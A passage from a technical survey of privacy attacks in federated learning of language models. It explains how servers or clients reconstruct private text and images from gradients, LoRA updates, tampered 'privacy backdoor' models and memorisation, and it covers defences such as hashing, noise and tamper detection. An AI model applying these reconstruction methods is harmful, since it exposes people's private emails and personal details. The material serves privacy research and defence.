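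However, d limits the span check, not the information in the gradient. Storing 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about four kilobytes, while the gradient of even a small language model has more than 100 million entries. Some parts of the gradient also keep tokens separate however many there are. For example, the embedding table has a row for each token in the vocabulary, which is how FILM could rebuild single sentences from batches of 128 in 2022.

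### SOMP looks for sentences that add up to the gradient

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, start from the fact that a client's gradient for a batch of B sentences is an average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

An attacker with a long list of candidate sentences could compute the gradient of each one and look for the B candidates whose gradients combine to give g. The combination is sparse because nearly all candidates get a weight of zero.

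To make the list, SOMP ranks the vocabulary by how well each token fits the first layer's gradient. It scores the fit separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step, and favours tokens that fit consistently across heads. Because SOMP ranks tokens instead of accepting or rejecting each one, it becomes less reliable but doesn't fail completely when the gradient sums many sentences. SOMP then builds sentences from the best tokens, guided by the second layer's gradient and by the model's score for how natural the text is.

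The last stage selects from the finished sentences. It picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to g, subtracts that candidate's contribution from g, and repeats the search on what remains. After each choice, it recalculates the weights of all the sentences chosen so far. It stops after at most B choices, so the attacker has to know the batch size. Removing this stage hurt the results more than removing any other.

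Li and Li tested SOMP from the position of a curious server. The table gives their results for GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and d = 4,096. The texts are IMDB film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. ROUGE-2 is like ROUGE-1 but compares word pairs.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER: ROUGE-1 | DAGER: ROUGE-2 | SOMP: ROUGE-1 | SOMP: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0.965 |
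| 2 | 0.932 | 0.720 | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.584 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.392 | 0.884 | 0.735 |

DAGER handles one long review well but tends to merge reviews with similar openings. SOMP separates them better. With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 0.76 and DAGER 0.32. Li and Li label these figures ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words appear in the right order. But their ROUGE-L figures for four and eight reviews match the ROUGE-2 figures above exactly, so the label may be wrong. They also plot results for batches of up to 128 reviews and say that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from them.

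It is harder to tell how far these tests went beyond d. On GPT-2, Li and Li report a ROUGE-1 of 0.68 for DAGER with eight reviews. Eight reviews of 200 tokens would hold 1,600 tokens, about twice GPT-2's d, and DAGER's performance had collapsed by then in its own paper's tests. The reviews may have been much shorter than the 200-token cut-off, or the two evaluations may differ otherwise. The results are good evidence that SOMP separates mixed sentences better than DAGER, but weaker evidence about what an attacker can recover above d.

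### What one client can work out about the others

Without secure aggregation, the server receives each client's update separately and has little need to recover data from a sum, but another client sees only the sum. Attacks on images had already shown that such a sum can leak data. The attack in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) recovered about 30% of the images from an average of four clients' updates, and a smaller share when there were more clients.

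In *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (2024), a single honest-but-curious client reconstructed other clients' pictures by comparing consecutive versions of the shared model.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, did the same for text. Their attacker is a client that follows the protocol and keeps the model it receives each round. If the server takes a plain gradient step with learning rate η, the attacker can recover the average gradient G from two consecutive models:

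G = (wₜ − wₜ₊₁) / η

With c clients of equal weight, the attacker then removes its own gradient:

R = (cG − g_own) / (c − 1)

Suppose the attacker's gradient for some weight is 2, and the other two clients' gradients are 5 and −1. The average G is 2, so R is (3 × 2 − 2) / 2 = 2, which is the exact average of the other clients' gradients. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the attack starts from the sum that every client receives.

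The paper calls this set-up FedAvg, but in its main description each client sends one gradient computed at the shared weights, which is FedSGD.

### Proposing, checking and subtracting sentences

The attacker first lists the other clients' tokens from the non-zero rows of the embedding table's gradient. It then builds candidate sentences from that list, word by word, using the gradient of the output table. In that gradient, the row for a token such as "biopsy" contains the model's final vector at every position that "biopsy" followed, plus a background that all rows share. If a partial sentence is correct, running it through the model produces one of those vectors. The attacker removes the background, compares the partial sentence's vector with the row for each possible next word, and favours close matches that also read naturally.

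Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one against R. A sentence in the sum contributes its gradient multiplied by some scale β, which is small when the average covers many sentences. For each word in the candidate, the attacker estimates β from the word's embedding row, then tests whether the same β also explains the word's error signal after the first layer, meaning how the loss changes with the layer's output wherever the word occurs. The attacker accepts the sentence only if at least three words pass, their scales agree, and one of the words is near the end of the sentence.

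A word that occurs in several sentences will usually fail this test, because its row mixes their contributions. Rare words, such as names and numbers, are more useful to the attacker. Subtraction makes more words usable. Suppose "biopsy" occurs in two sentences, and the attacker confirms one of them from its other words. Once the attacker subtracts that sentence, the row for "biopsy" reflects only the other one. The attacker subtracts all confirmed sentences from the original R₀,

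R = R₀ − Σₓ βₓ ∇ℓ(w; x)

and searches again until a pass finds nothing new.

SOMP also subtracts as it goes, but it chooses from a fixed list and does not confirm a sentence before subtracting it. In one test with 128 film-review sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues' attack found 51 in its first pass and a total of 100 after seven more. The attack recovered nothing when they removed the comparison with the output table, and 48 sentences when they removed only the preference for natural text.

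### How many sentences the attack recovered

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the full attack on GPT-J-6B and two smaller open models, Pythia-160M (d = 768) and Pythia-410M (d = 1,024). The private texts were SST-2 film reviews, Enron emails and biomedical text from PubMed. They counted a sentence as recovered only if every token was correct.

The main result is exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from sums with up to four times as many tokens as d. Recovery rates were higher for some sums with fewer tokens relative to d. With Pythia-160M and 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens each, at most about 2.7 times d in total, the attack recovered 100 sentences from SST-2, 117 from PubMed and 123 from Enron. The recovered emails included names, phone numbers and a street address.

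The token counts assume that every sentence reaches the maximum length, so they could overstate how far a test exceeded d. The SST-2 test exceeded d (768) even without this assumption, because the attacker correctly identified 866 different tokens.

The attack is also fairly quick. On one GPU, it took about a minute or less for 32 sentences of up to eight tokens, and 11 to 19 minutes for 64 sentences of up to 16 tokens.

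Recovery falls steeply in larger sums. With 512 sentences of up to 16 tokens each, a total of up to nearly eleven times d for Pythia-160M, the attack recovered 42 sentences from SST-2, 48 from Enron and 76 from PubMed. One reason is that the method can separate the words' error signals only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the width of the small network inside the first layer, which is usually four times d. Repeats of a word do not count towards this limit, but they mix signals from different sentences and make the checks harder.

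The paper describes its method as the first to succeed above d. That claim is fair if success means recovering many sentences exactly and checking each one, which FILM, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, did not do.

### Why the rival attacks scored zero

DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any of these tests, including those with far fewer than d tokens. DAGER's failure is surprising because the smallest test had at most 256 tokens, a third of the limit for Pythia-160M, and the DAGER paper reports scores above 0.99 on 32 film-review sentences when GPT-2 was being trained to predict the next token.

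Shrikanth and colleagues' main explanation is that DAGER always misses the last token of each sentence in next-token training, so even a sentence it otherwise recovers in full doesn't count as an exact match. The new attack can find the last token from the output table's gradient, where that token appears as a target.

The scoring rule cannot fully explain the new attack's better results, because the attack also did better on partial matches in almost all settings. The researchers stopped each DAGER search after ten million steps and scored unfinished runs as zero. They also left the d − 20 remedy out of the main tests, although it produced no candidates when they tried it on some of the failed cases. They tested FILM on models without further training on the private text, which removed the benefit it gets from memorisation. They rebuilt SOMP from its description because they had no access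 to the original code.

Tests by Kalikman and colleagues suggest that DAGER performs much better below d than these zeros imply. In those tests, which left the last token out of the scoring, DAGER recovered most of the text from undefended gradients. The comparison is more convincing above d, where DAGER's failure follows from its mathematics.

### Longer texts, other models and other optimisers

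The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was correct. Precision stayed at 100% with more clients or sentences, but fell with longer texts. With 32 Enron texts, the attack recovered everything at maximum lengths of 16 to 48 tokens. Precision was 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96, and recovery fell sharply. A text of 96 tokens is a short paragraph, so the results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on whole clinical notes or contracts.

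The full attack also needs a parallel-residual model, such as Pythia or GPT-J, in which the attention step and the small network in each layer take the same input. In the first layer, that input depends only on the current token, so the attacker can calculate it for every word on the list. The calculation fails for sequential models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral, because attention mixes in information from other words before the small network receives its input.

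A reduced version of the attack works on sequential models, but much less well. On GPT-2 it accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them correct, and it accepted none from the largest sums. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 short film-review sentences. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding table for input and output, which makes the word list much noisier, so the sequential architecture may not be the only reason for its weaker results.

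The attacker must also be able to turn the change in weights back into a gradient. Weighting clients by the size of their data made no difference, and the attack still recovered 101 of 128 sentences. But it recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average gradient. In the first round, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

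Recovery did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, probably because the weights moved so little during local training that the total change stayed close to a multiple of one gradient. Clients that use Adam locally, as is common for language models, would send updates that are less like a gradient. Rounding could also matter, because the attacker subtracts two nearly identical sets of weights. The precision test compared two ways of doing 32-bit calculations, so it does not show what happens when a server sends out 16-bit weights.

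### Clipping and noise

Clipping shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set length without changing its direction. Clipping had no effect on the attack, which still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. This makes sense because the attacker estimates each sentence's scale anyway, and a smaller scale fits just as well.

Random noise reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to zero at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. The checks require close numerical agreement between several parts of the gradient, and noise disturbs each part differently.

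SOMP degrades more gradually as noise increases. For a single film-review sentence on GPT-2, Li and Li report a ROUGE-1 of 0.78 with noise of standard deviation 0.00001, 0.27 at 0.0001 and 0.10 at 0.0005. They did not test noise on larger batches. TIGER also tolerates some noise, but it requires the number of tokens to be below d, so none of these experiments shows recovery from a noisy sum over more than d tokens.

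A zero score is still a weak reason to rely on a small amount of uncalibrated noise, because noise that stopped DAGER completely did not stop TIGER.

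## Leakage from adapter updates and from a server that alters the model

The attacks described so far mostly use gradients of a whole model, but clients that fine-tune a large model usually train and send only LoRA matrices or other small added parts. Many researchers have regarded this as safer because fewer numbers leave the client, and the older gradient-matching attacks do succeed less often against such updates, as Sami, Sen and colleagues acknowledge in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (CVPR 2025). But those attacks assume an honest server, and a server that alters the model can do much better.

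### What a passive server can read from LoRA gradients

In LoRA's correction BAx, the gradient of the matrix A has r rows, where r is the rank, and each row is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors. DAGER's span check therefore works on LoRA too, but only if the batch has no more than r tokens. Typical ranks run from 1 to 64, while a 120-word paragraph has about 160 tokens. At rank 16, the server receives only 16 weighted sums of those 160 vectors, so the check fails.

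With more tokens than r, the gradient spans only a small part of the space that the tokens occupy, so even the correct candidates generally fail the check. This is the opposite of what happens with more tokens than d, when every candidate passes. Suppose the client has two tokens with vectors (1,2,0) and (0,1,1). At rank 1 the server might receive only their sum, (1,3,1), and neither token's vector is a multiple of that sum.

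*DAGER* avoided this problem in its LoRA test by using a rank of 256 and batches of four film-review sentences. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack scored about 0.95 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. The researchers also trained the model for three epochs before attacking it. The gradient for A is zero until B moves away from its starting value of zero.

Other attacks suggest that the rank limit comes from the span check, not from LoRA updates in general. In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) break the gradient down differently and report reconstructing larger batches and longer texts better than earlier attacks did, including when clients train only small added parts. The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) needs only the gradients of the adapters at the embedding and first layer, so it could run on one consumer graphics card too small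 for the full model.

Larger batches can reduce leakage. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested ReCIT, an attack that extracts personal information by combining tokens found in the gradient with what the model has memorised. The attack's success rate fell as the batch size grew from 2 to 16 to 128, on three datasets, including Enron emails, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

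### How an altered model separates the tokens

A passive server has to separate the training data contributions mixed together in the updates it receives, but a malicious server can control how they are mixed because clients usually download both the frozen part of the model and the LoRA matrices from it.

Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, designed such an attack for LoRA. It uses the gradient for B, which has r columns. In an honest model, many tokens contribute to each column. The malicious server shapes the frozen layers so that they pass the token vectors along almost unchanged, and so that each column responds far more strongly to the token at one chosen position. Column k of the gradient is then approximately

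Σᵢ αₖᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the vector of the token at position i, and the weight αₖᵢ is much larger for one position than for all the others. If the weights for three tokens are 100, 1 and 1, the column points almost exactly along the first token's vector. The server removes the part of the vector that encodes the position and looks up the closest entry in the vocabulary. It does not have to search for the word order, since it chose the position in advance.

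One LoRA matrix can reveal at most r tokens in this way, so the attack uses different layers to target different positions. This raises the limit to r times the number of layers the attack can use. In a 12-layer model where the attack can use 11 layers, a rank of 16 would in principle let it recover up to 176 tokens, enough for the 160-token paragraph. A very low rank doesn't protect against the attack either, since Sami and colleagues matched the result of a single layer at rank 16 by using several layers at rank 2.

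### What MineGrad recovered

Sami and colleagues simulated 100 clients fine-tuning a text classifier. They used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa (a later model of the same design), with texts from five public datasets, including news, restaurant reviews and questions posted on Yahoo. For single passages of 16 tokens at rank 4, the attack's average ROUGE-L was 1.0 on three of the four models and between 0.91 and 0.94 on the larger BERT. On GPT-2, the attack recovered more than 99% of tokens. DAGER's results in the same setting got much worse once the rank fell below 16, the number of tokens in the passage.

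Longer passages are harder to recover. With 32 tokens and the same number of layers, recovery fell to about 79%, though it improved when the attack used more layers or also altered the word embeddings. The detailed results stop at 32 tokens, so the attack on a full paragraph has only been calculated, not tested.

Ordinary training settings had only a modest effect on the attack. When clients used the Adam optimiser for one local step, the attack still recovered every token of the 16-token passages. With attention dropout at a rate of 0.1, it recovered 92% to 95% of the tokens, and at a rate of 0.4 it recovered about 60%.

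Adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 did not stop the attack, but clipping the gradients to 1 did. Clipping may not stop a more careful attacker, because it preserves direction, and the attack in the Adam test worked by comparing directions.

### Adapters and images

LoRA is one of several ways to train a small part of a model. Another is to train adapters, which are small networks inserted after the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer. An adapter compresses each vector of length d to r numbers, applies a function that largely blocks negative values, and expands the result back to length d. Each of its r neurons has a weight vector and a constant called a bias.

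The server can also use the blocking function to isolate inputs. Suppose only one input y gets through a neuron, and the loss changes with the neuron's output at rate δ. The gradient is then δy for the neuron's weights and δ for its bias, so dividing the first by the second gives y exactly. When several inputs get through, the server can compare two neurons with slightly different thresholds. If only one input passes the first neuron but not the second, the difference between their gradients isolates that input.

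In the CVPR attack, PEFTLeak, Sami and colleagues designed the frozen layers of a vision transformer so that pieces of the client's images reached the adapters intact. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The server needs a public set of similar images to set useful thresholds. It spreads the attack across many adapters because each has few neurons.

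With adapters of width 64 and a batch of 32 small CIFAR-100 photographs, the attack recovered 110 of 128 patches. On TinyImageNet, whose images have 16 patches each, it recovered about 81% of patches. Narrower adapters slowed the attack but did not prevent it. At width 8, one round revealed only one patch of an example image, but the server recovered the whole image in five rounds by sending newly altered adapters each time.

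Both attacks weaken as the batch grows. The table shows the share of tokens MineGrad recovered, as a range across the five text datasets, and the share of patches PEFTLeak recovered from full-size ImageNet photographs.

| Examples in the batch | MineGrad: text tokens | PEFTLeak: image patches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% | 84.7% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% | 73.2% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% | 62.6% |

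The percentages for text overstate how complete the leak is. With 64 sentences in a batch, MineGrad obtains the average of the 64 words at each position and picks the vocabulary entries that best match it. The result is a separate list of words for each position, with nothing to show which words belong to the same sentence. PEFTLeak marks the patches of each image with a common tag, so the server can reassemble the images.

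### Changing the architecture and leaving the weights alone

Although both attacks depend on abnormal weights, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, obtained recognisable images from a LoRA-tuned vision transformer with normal ones. They describe their server as honest-but-curious because it follows the training protocol and does not poison any weights, but it also chooses an architecture that leaks more.

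A transformer's positional embeddings are vectors that encode where each patch was in the image. Ordinary LoRA training freezes them, so the update contains little information about patch positions, and reconstructions often have patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues added trainable positional embeddings to every layer. Clients then send gradients for these too, and the server can use them to put the patches in order.

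The researchers combined this with GIAS, an existing attack that searches only the images a generator can produce for one whose gradient matches. The table compares GIAS with and without the added embeddings on a gradient from a single image. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy, and a rise of 10 dB means a tenfold drop in squared error. SSIM compares the structure of two images and is 1 when they are identical. LPIPS estimates how different they look to a person, so lower is better.

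| Images | PSNR without / with | SSIM without / with | LPIPS without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 15.8 / 25.9 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.120 / 0.022 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.7 / 19.5 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.0 / 20.8 | 0.07 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.09 |

These are large gains, and some of the reconstructed faces and cars are individually recognisable. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the image labels and had a generator trained on similar pictures. The face generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a selection from CelebA, although the researchers report no overlap between its data and the clients' data. The main CIFAR-10 result also used a rank of 128 and started both LoRA matrices from random values. With B starting at zero, as is standard, PSNR was 23.5. Lowering the rank to 16 barely changed the benefit of the extra embeddings.

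Batch size mattered much more. PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.0 for a batch of 4, 13.7 for 16 and 11.8 for 32. When clients trained on 16 images for two to eight steps under FedAvg, PSNR was between 13.1 and 13.6. An older attack without the new embeddings reached about 14 in the same tests, although its reconstructions scored worse on LPIPS. The evidence for serious leakage is therefore strong for gradients of one or a few images but weak for ordinary FedAvg updates.

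Badiya and colleagues argue that their server counts as honest because clients benefit from the new design. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on the cars dataset. These gains make the change easy to justify to clients, but a server that makes it to see more of their data is doing more than passively observing.

### Would clients notice an altered model?

A model altered for MineGrad is useless for its official task. Its layers no longer process language, and it assigns nearly all the probability to one class whatever the input. Sami and colleagues argue that clients may not notice, because they often download models without verifying them, and phones tend to train overnight while charging, when nobody is watching the loss. The attack also needs only one round, so the server may have the data before anyone complains about accuracy.

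This is plausible for phones but less so for a few hospitals or drug firms, whose engineers would look at the first results. It also assumes that the client's software doesn't check the model's performance. Training computes the loss before the gradient, so the software could compare the loss with a normal range and refuse to send an update if the loss was far above it.

Badiya and colleagues ran PEFTLeak during a full course of FedAvg training, and both its reconstructions and the model's accuracy collapsed as the altered weights changed. This suggests that a server can't alter the model once and keep collecting data as training continues. It is weaker evidence against an attack in the first round, or one in which the server sends newly altered adapters every round, as in the five-round test.

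Tampering does not have to hurt performance either. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pre-trained models, including transformers, so that fine-tuning captured individual training examples that the attacker could later reconstruct. Their attack requires full fine-tuning. Sami and colleagues cite it as an attack that preserves training performance, and they leave an equally stealthy attack on LoRA to future work.

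Feng and Tramèr mainly considered models downloaded from public repositories, where the attacker could be whoever uploaded the model, even if the federated server is honest. They also found that a tampered model lets an attacker extract nearly as much information as a differential privacy guarantee permits. Developers who accept a loose guarantee because they assume real attacks extract far less than it permits cannot rely on that assumption if they cannot trust the model.

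### Checking the model before training

A client can check the file it receives against a published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A different paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), about poisoned models that make membership inference easier, recommends that developers publish these hashes and that users insist on them. According to the paper, this should make it harder to pass off altered re-uploads of public models as the originals, but it does not test this.

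A matching hash shows only that the model file is the one its developer released. It doesn't help if the developer is the attacker, or if the client gets both the file and the hash from the same dishonest server. It also covers only the frozen model, because the LoRA matrices change every round.

A client could instead get the public model directly from its developer and accept only LoRA matrices from the server. This should stop MineGrad as published, because the attack needs to alter both the frozen layers and the LoRA matrices. Sami and colleagues did not test this defense. The client still has to trust the developer, and cannot use this defense when the server's owner trained the model privately and is its only source.

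The remaining option is to examine the model for signs of tampering. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for attacks that make one example dominate a batch. For each layer, the client divides the size of the largest single-example gradient by the sum of the sizes of the others. Three examples with gradients of size 1 give 0.5, while sizes of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give 50. In their experiments on image models, every successful attack of this type produced an unusually high value, and attacks weakened enough to produce a normal value failed.

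The test would probably miss MineGrad, which makes one position dominate but leaves the sentences in a batch with roughly equal influence. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, found a similar gap when an attack that inserts a conspicuous extra layer to capture many images at once left the values close to zero. Inspecting the weights should work better against MineGrad, since whole matrices in the altered layers contain only zeros.

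Garov and colleagues also built SEER, an attack meant to evade both kinds of inspection. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so the weights come from ordinary training. No example stands out in the gradient until the decoder has processed it. SEER recovered images from batches of up to 512.

Wang and Li argue that even SEER is not a practical threat. The attack works best with batch normalisation, which adjusts each image using statistics of the whole batch, but transformers normally use layer normalisation, which treats each example separately. Without the batch statistics, the chance of singling out exactly one image from a large batch drops from over 90% to about 37%. Wang and Li also argue that several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes. This argument is weaker for LoRA, because local training leaves the frozen layers exactly as the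 server sent them.

Their own detector runs five training steps on 128 of the client's examples and checks whether the average, spread or largest value of the weights in selected layers jumps abnormally. This took less than a second on a desktop with a fast graphics card. On a small image network, one known attack produced a deviation score of nearly 100 billion, while an unaltered network stayed below 4,000 throughout training. The reported measurements do not cover language models or LoRA. Frozen weights do not change during the five steps, so the detector would need a different way to check them.

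None of these weight tests would detect the design by Badiya and colleagues, because its weights are normal. Wang and Li point out that client software often rejects or ignores weights for layers missing from its own copy of the model, but that doesn't help here because the server supplies the model's definition from the start. A client could still find the extra embeddings by comparing the architecture with the public version, and refuse them. In tests by Badiya and colleagues, leaving out the embeddings lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on the cars dataset.

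## What the shared model reveals about its training data

Even if clients refuse to train an altered model and secure aggregation hides their individual updates, every client still receives the shared model. That model may be able to reproduce some of its training text, which researchers call memorisation. Exploiting memorisation doesn't require access to gradients, because any client can prompt the model after each round, and so can anyone who uses it later.

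Each training step raises the probability the model assigns to the next token of a training text. Common phrases appear in thousands of texts, so the model can predict them from general patterns. A patient's phone number may appear in only one record, so the model can predict its digits reliably only by storing them in its weights.

Centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data, also causes memorisation. Only the difference in memorisation between centralised and federated training is due to federation, and measuring it requires training on the same data both ways. Most studies of federated leakage don't do this.

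### Extraction and membership inference

An extraction test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the rest. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) count a passage as memorised if the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly when choosing the most likely token at each step. The score is the share of passages memorised, and a second score also counts close copies.

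Researchers often plant known passages, called canaries, in the training data so that they know what to look for. A canary's exposure measures how strongly the model favours it over similar passages that were not in the data. The researchers rank N such passages by the probability the model gives them, and compute

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

A canary ranked first among 5,000 passages has an exposure of 12.3, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. A secret with high exposure is easier to guess even if the model never writes it out.

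Membership inference means deciding whether a given record x was in the training data. A common method compares the shared model with a reference model that has not trained on the clients' data:

ratio = P_reference(x) / P_shared(x)

If the ratio falls below a chosen threshold, the attacker labels x a member. Recall is the share of true members that the attacker finds, and precision is the share of "member" labels that are correct. High recall alone proves little, because labeling every record a member gives 100% recall. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) scores attacks by their advantage, which is recall minus the share of non-members wrongly labeled members. Advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect inference.

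### Prompting the shared model

In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether averaging many clients' updates leaves only general knowledge in the shared model. Four clients fine-tuned Llama models for 60 rounds, mainly on Enron emails, and each client used each text only once. The attacker was one of the clients and saw only the shared model.

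In the first test, the attacker prompted the model with only a start-of-text token and let it generate 30 texts at random. The researchers scored each text by its ROUGE-L overlap with its best match in the training data. The average score for the top 10% of texts approached 1 as training went on, but that average covers only three texts.

Many Enron emails are also automated messages written from a template. One of the paper's examples is a confirmation of a share purchase. The generated version has the same wording and the same personal details, which the researchers blacked out, but a different date, price and number of shares.

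In the second test, the attacker had the first 80% of an email and asked the model for the rest. The table gives the average ROUGE-L over all rounds, and the share of endings that scored above 0.95.

| Model | Average ROUGE-L | Above 0.95, rounds 1–10 | Above 0.95, rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.130 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3B | 0.162 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B | 0.181 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
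| Llama 13B | 0.191 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Leakage grew with model size, and the differences were statistically significant. But the 13B model belongs to the older Llama 2 family, so comparing it with the smaller models does not isolate the effect of size.

An ending can reveal private details without matching the original text word for word. Guo and colleagues checked by hand the best 30% of the 8B model's endings after the last round. Of the 118 names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and web links in them, 44 were correct (37%), up from 17% after the third round. The model could have copied some of the correct details from the prompt, since a name in an email's subject line often appears again further down.

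Leakage fell when the attacker had less information, either because the prompt contained only the first 30% of the email or because the researchers had replaced about 40% of its words with synonyms. The study shows that federated training doesn't prevent extraction, but it had no centrally trained model for comparison, so it can't show whether federated training reduces extraction.

### Comparing one round with the next

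Unlike an ordinary user, a client in a federation sees every version of the model. Guo and colleagues used this to improve their attack. If clients have just trained on a text, its tokens should have become more likely since the last round, even where other tokens are still more likely. The attack therefore multiplies the new model's probability for each token by a weight that grows with the increase.

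Suppose a prompt ends with "call me at", and the model's probability for the digit 5 has fallen from 0.45 to 0.40 while its probability for 7 has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The current model still gives 5 the higher probability, but with a fairly sharp weighting, the attack would select 7 about three times out of four.

This raised leakage by about 10% when the model wrote freely. For the 8B model completing emails, the increase is 13.4% in the results section but 21.4% in the introduction. The increase was small on Reddit comments, which are short and contain few names.

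Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, found that older versions of the model can leak more than the final one. They simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 700 rounds. Some clients, the victims, held canaries containing invented phone numbers, card numbers and addresses. The canaries' exposure was higher in rounds where a victim took part and fell between those rounds. No victim took part after round 650, and exposure kept falling. A client that saves earlier models can therefore recover details that later training would have erased.

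The attacker first has to work out which rounds to look at. Rashid and colleagues noticed that unusual strings such as card numbers mostly change certain layers near the end of the model. Their attacker fine-tunes its own copies of the model with and without made-up secrets, then looks for saved models whose changes resemble those in the copies trained with secrets. With one victim, this method found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it picked were correct.

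### How a client can increase the leak

Rashid and colleagues also found that an attacking client can strengthen the model's memorization of other clients' secrets. The attacker estimates how training on secrets changed the sensitive layers, then pushes those weights further in the same direction. This makes the model more likely to produce the secrets while barely affecting its predictions of ordinary English.

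The attacker can alter its saved models after training, which affects nobody else. It can also mix an altered model into the updates it sends during training, so that the shared model retains more of its training data. A server that follows the protocol can help the attacker by passing on the victims' own models and disclosing when they took part.

The table shows how many of 200 canaries the attacker reconstructed from models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

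| Attack | Gemma-2B | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client alters saved models after training | 125 | 111 | 88 |
| Client also sends altered updates | 137 | 124 | 95 |
| The same, with help from the server | 142 | 139 | 110 |

The paper's headline rate of up to 71% refers to the 142 canaries in the last row, which the attacker recovered with the server's help. Without that help, the attacker recovered at most 137, or 69%, which is nearly as serious. Altering the saved models gave 15–18% better results on Gemma and GPT-2 than prompting the same models unaltered. When the server broke the protocol and made the victims take part in every round, the attacker recovered 164 canaries from GPT-2.

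These rates depend on conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the words before each secret and gets three guesses. Knowing those words is plausible for a standard message such as "Your verification code is", but less so for a doctor's free text. The researchers also repeated canaries in the data, up to 50 times in their main settings, and leakage rose with repetition.

Results on real secrets were similar but a little lower. The strongest attack on Gemma recovered 80 of 125 sensitive passages in Enron emails. Altering the saved models made little difference on these emails unless the attacker also interfered during training. More than half of the passages occurred at least twice in the emails, so repetition occurs in real data as well as in artificial tests.

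The alteration also works without federation. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B centrally, it raised the number of canaries they could extract from 11 to 32 of 200. Federation adds access to earlier models and a way to influence training.

### Guessing who was in the data

The abstract of the same paper reports a 29% gain in membership-inference recall without naming the baseline. The counts for BERT on the Wikipedia data give more detail, and the advantage here is calculated from them. The test contained 200 real canaries and 200 imitations with a different secret part.

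| Attack | Recall | Imitations labelled as members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 24.5% | 33.5% | −0.090 |
| Earlier models from victims' rounds | 34.5% | 31.0% | 0.035 |
| Client alters saved models | 49.5% | 37.0% | 0.125 |
| Client also sends altered updates | 57.5% | 40.5% | 0.170 |
| The same, with help from the server | 61.0% | 43.5% | 0.175 |

Much of the rise in recall comes from labelling more records as members, including false ones. On the final model the attacker did worse than random guessing, and the strongest attack got only 59% of the labels right. Telling a real phone number from a fake one in the same sentence is a hard test, but these results are much weaker evidence of a leak than the reconstructions.

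Earlier research on membership inference in federations gave the attacker more power. Nasr and colleagues described the first attack by a dishonest server in 2019, and it needed several rounds of updates. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues cut this to one round, but their attacker also had to train a separate neural network. The attack that Vu and colleagues published in 2024 needs neither. Their server sets the weights of two trainable layers so that one neuron computes

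z = max(τ − ‖x − t‖₁, 0)

where t is the vector for the target, x is the vector for one of the client's inputs, ‖x − t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and τ is a small threshold. The neuron responds only if x is practically identical to t. The gradient of its bias is therefore non-zero if the client has the target and zero if it doesn't. Vu and colleagues proved that this attack has an advantage of 1 when clients use no protection, and they designed a similar one for attention layers.

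Their attack needs a client's gradient and a server that tampers with the model, as do the LoRA attacks by Sami and colleagues. The attack by Rashid and colleagues needs neither, so any participant can use it, but its results are far less certain.

### Does federation reduce memorisation?

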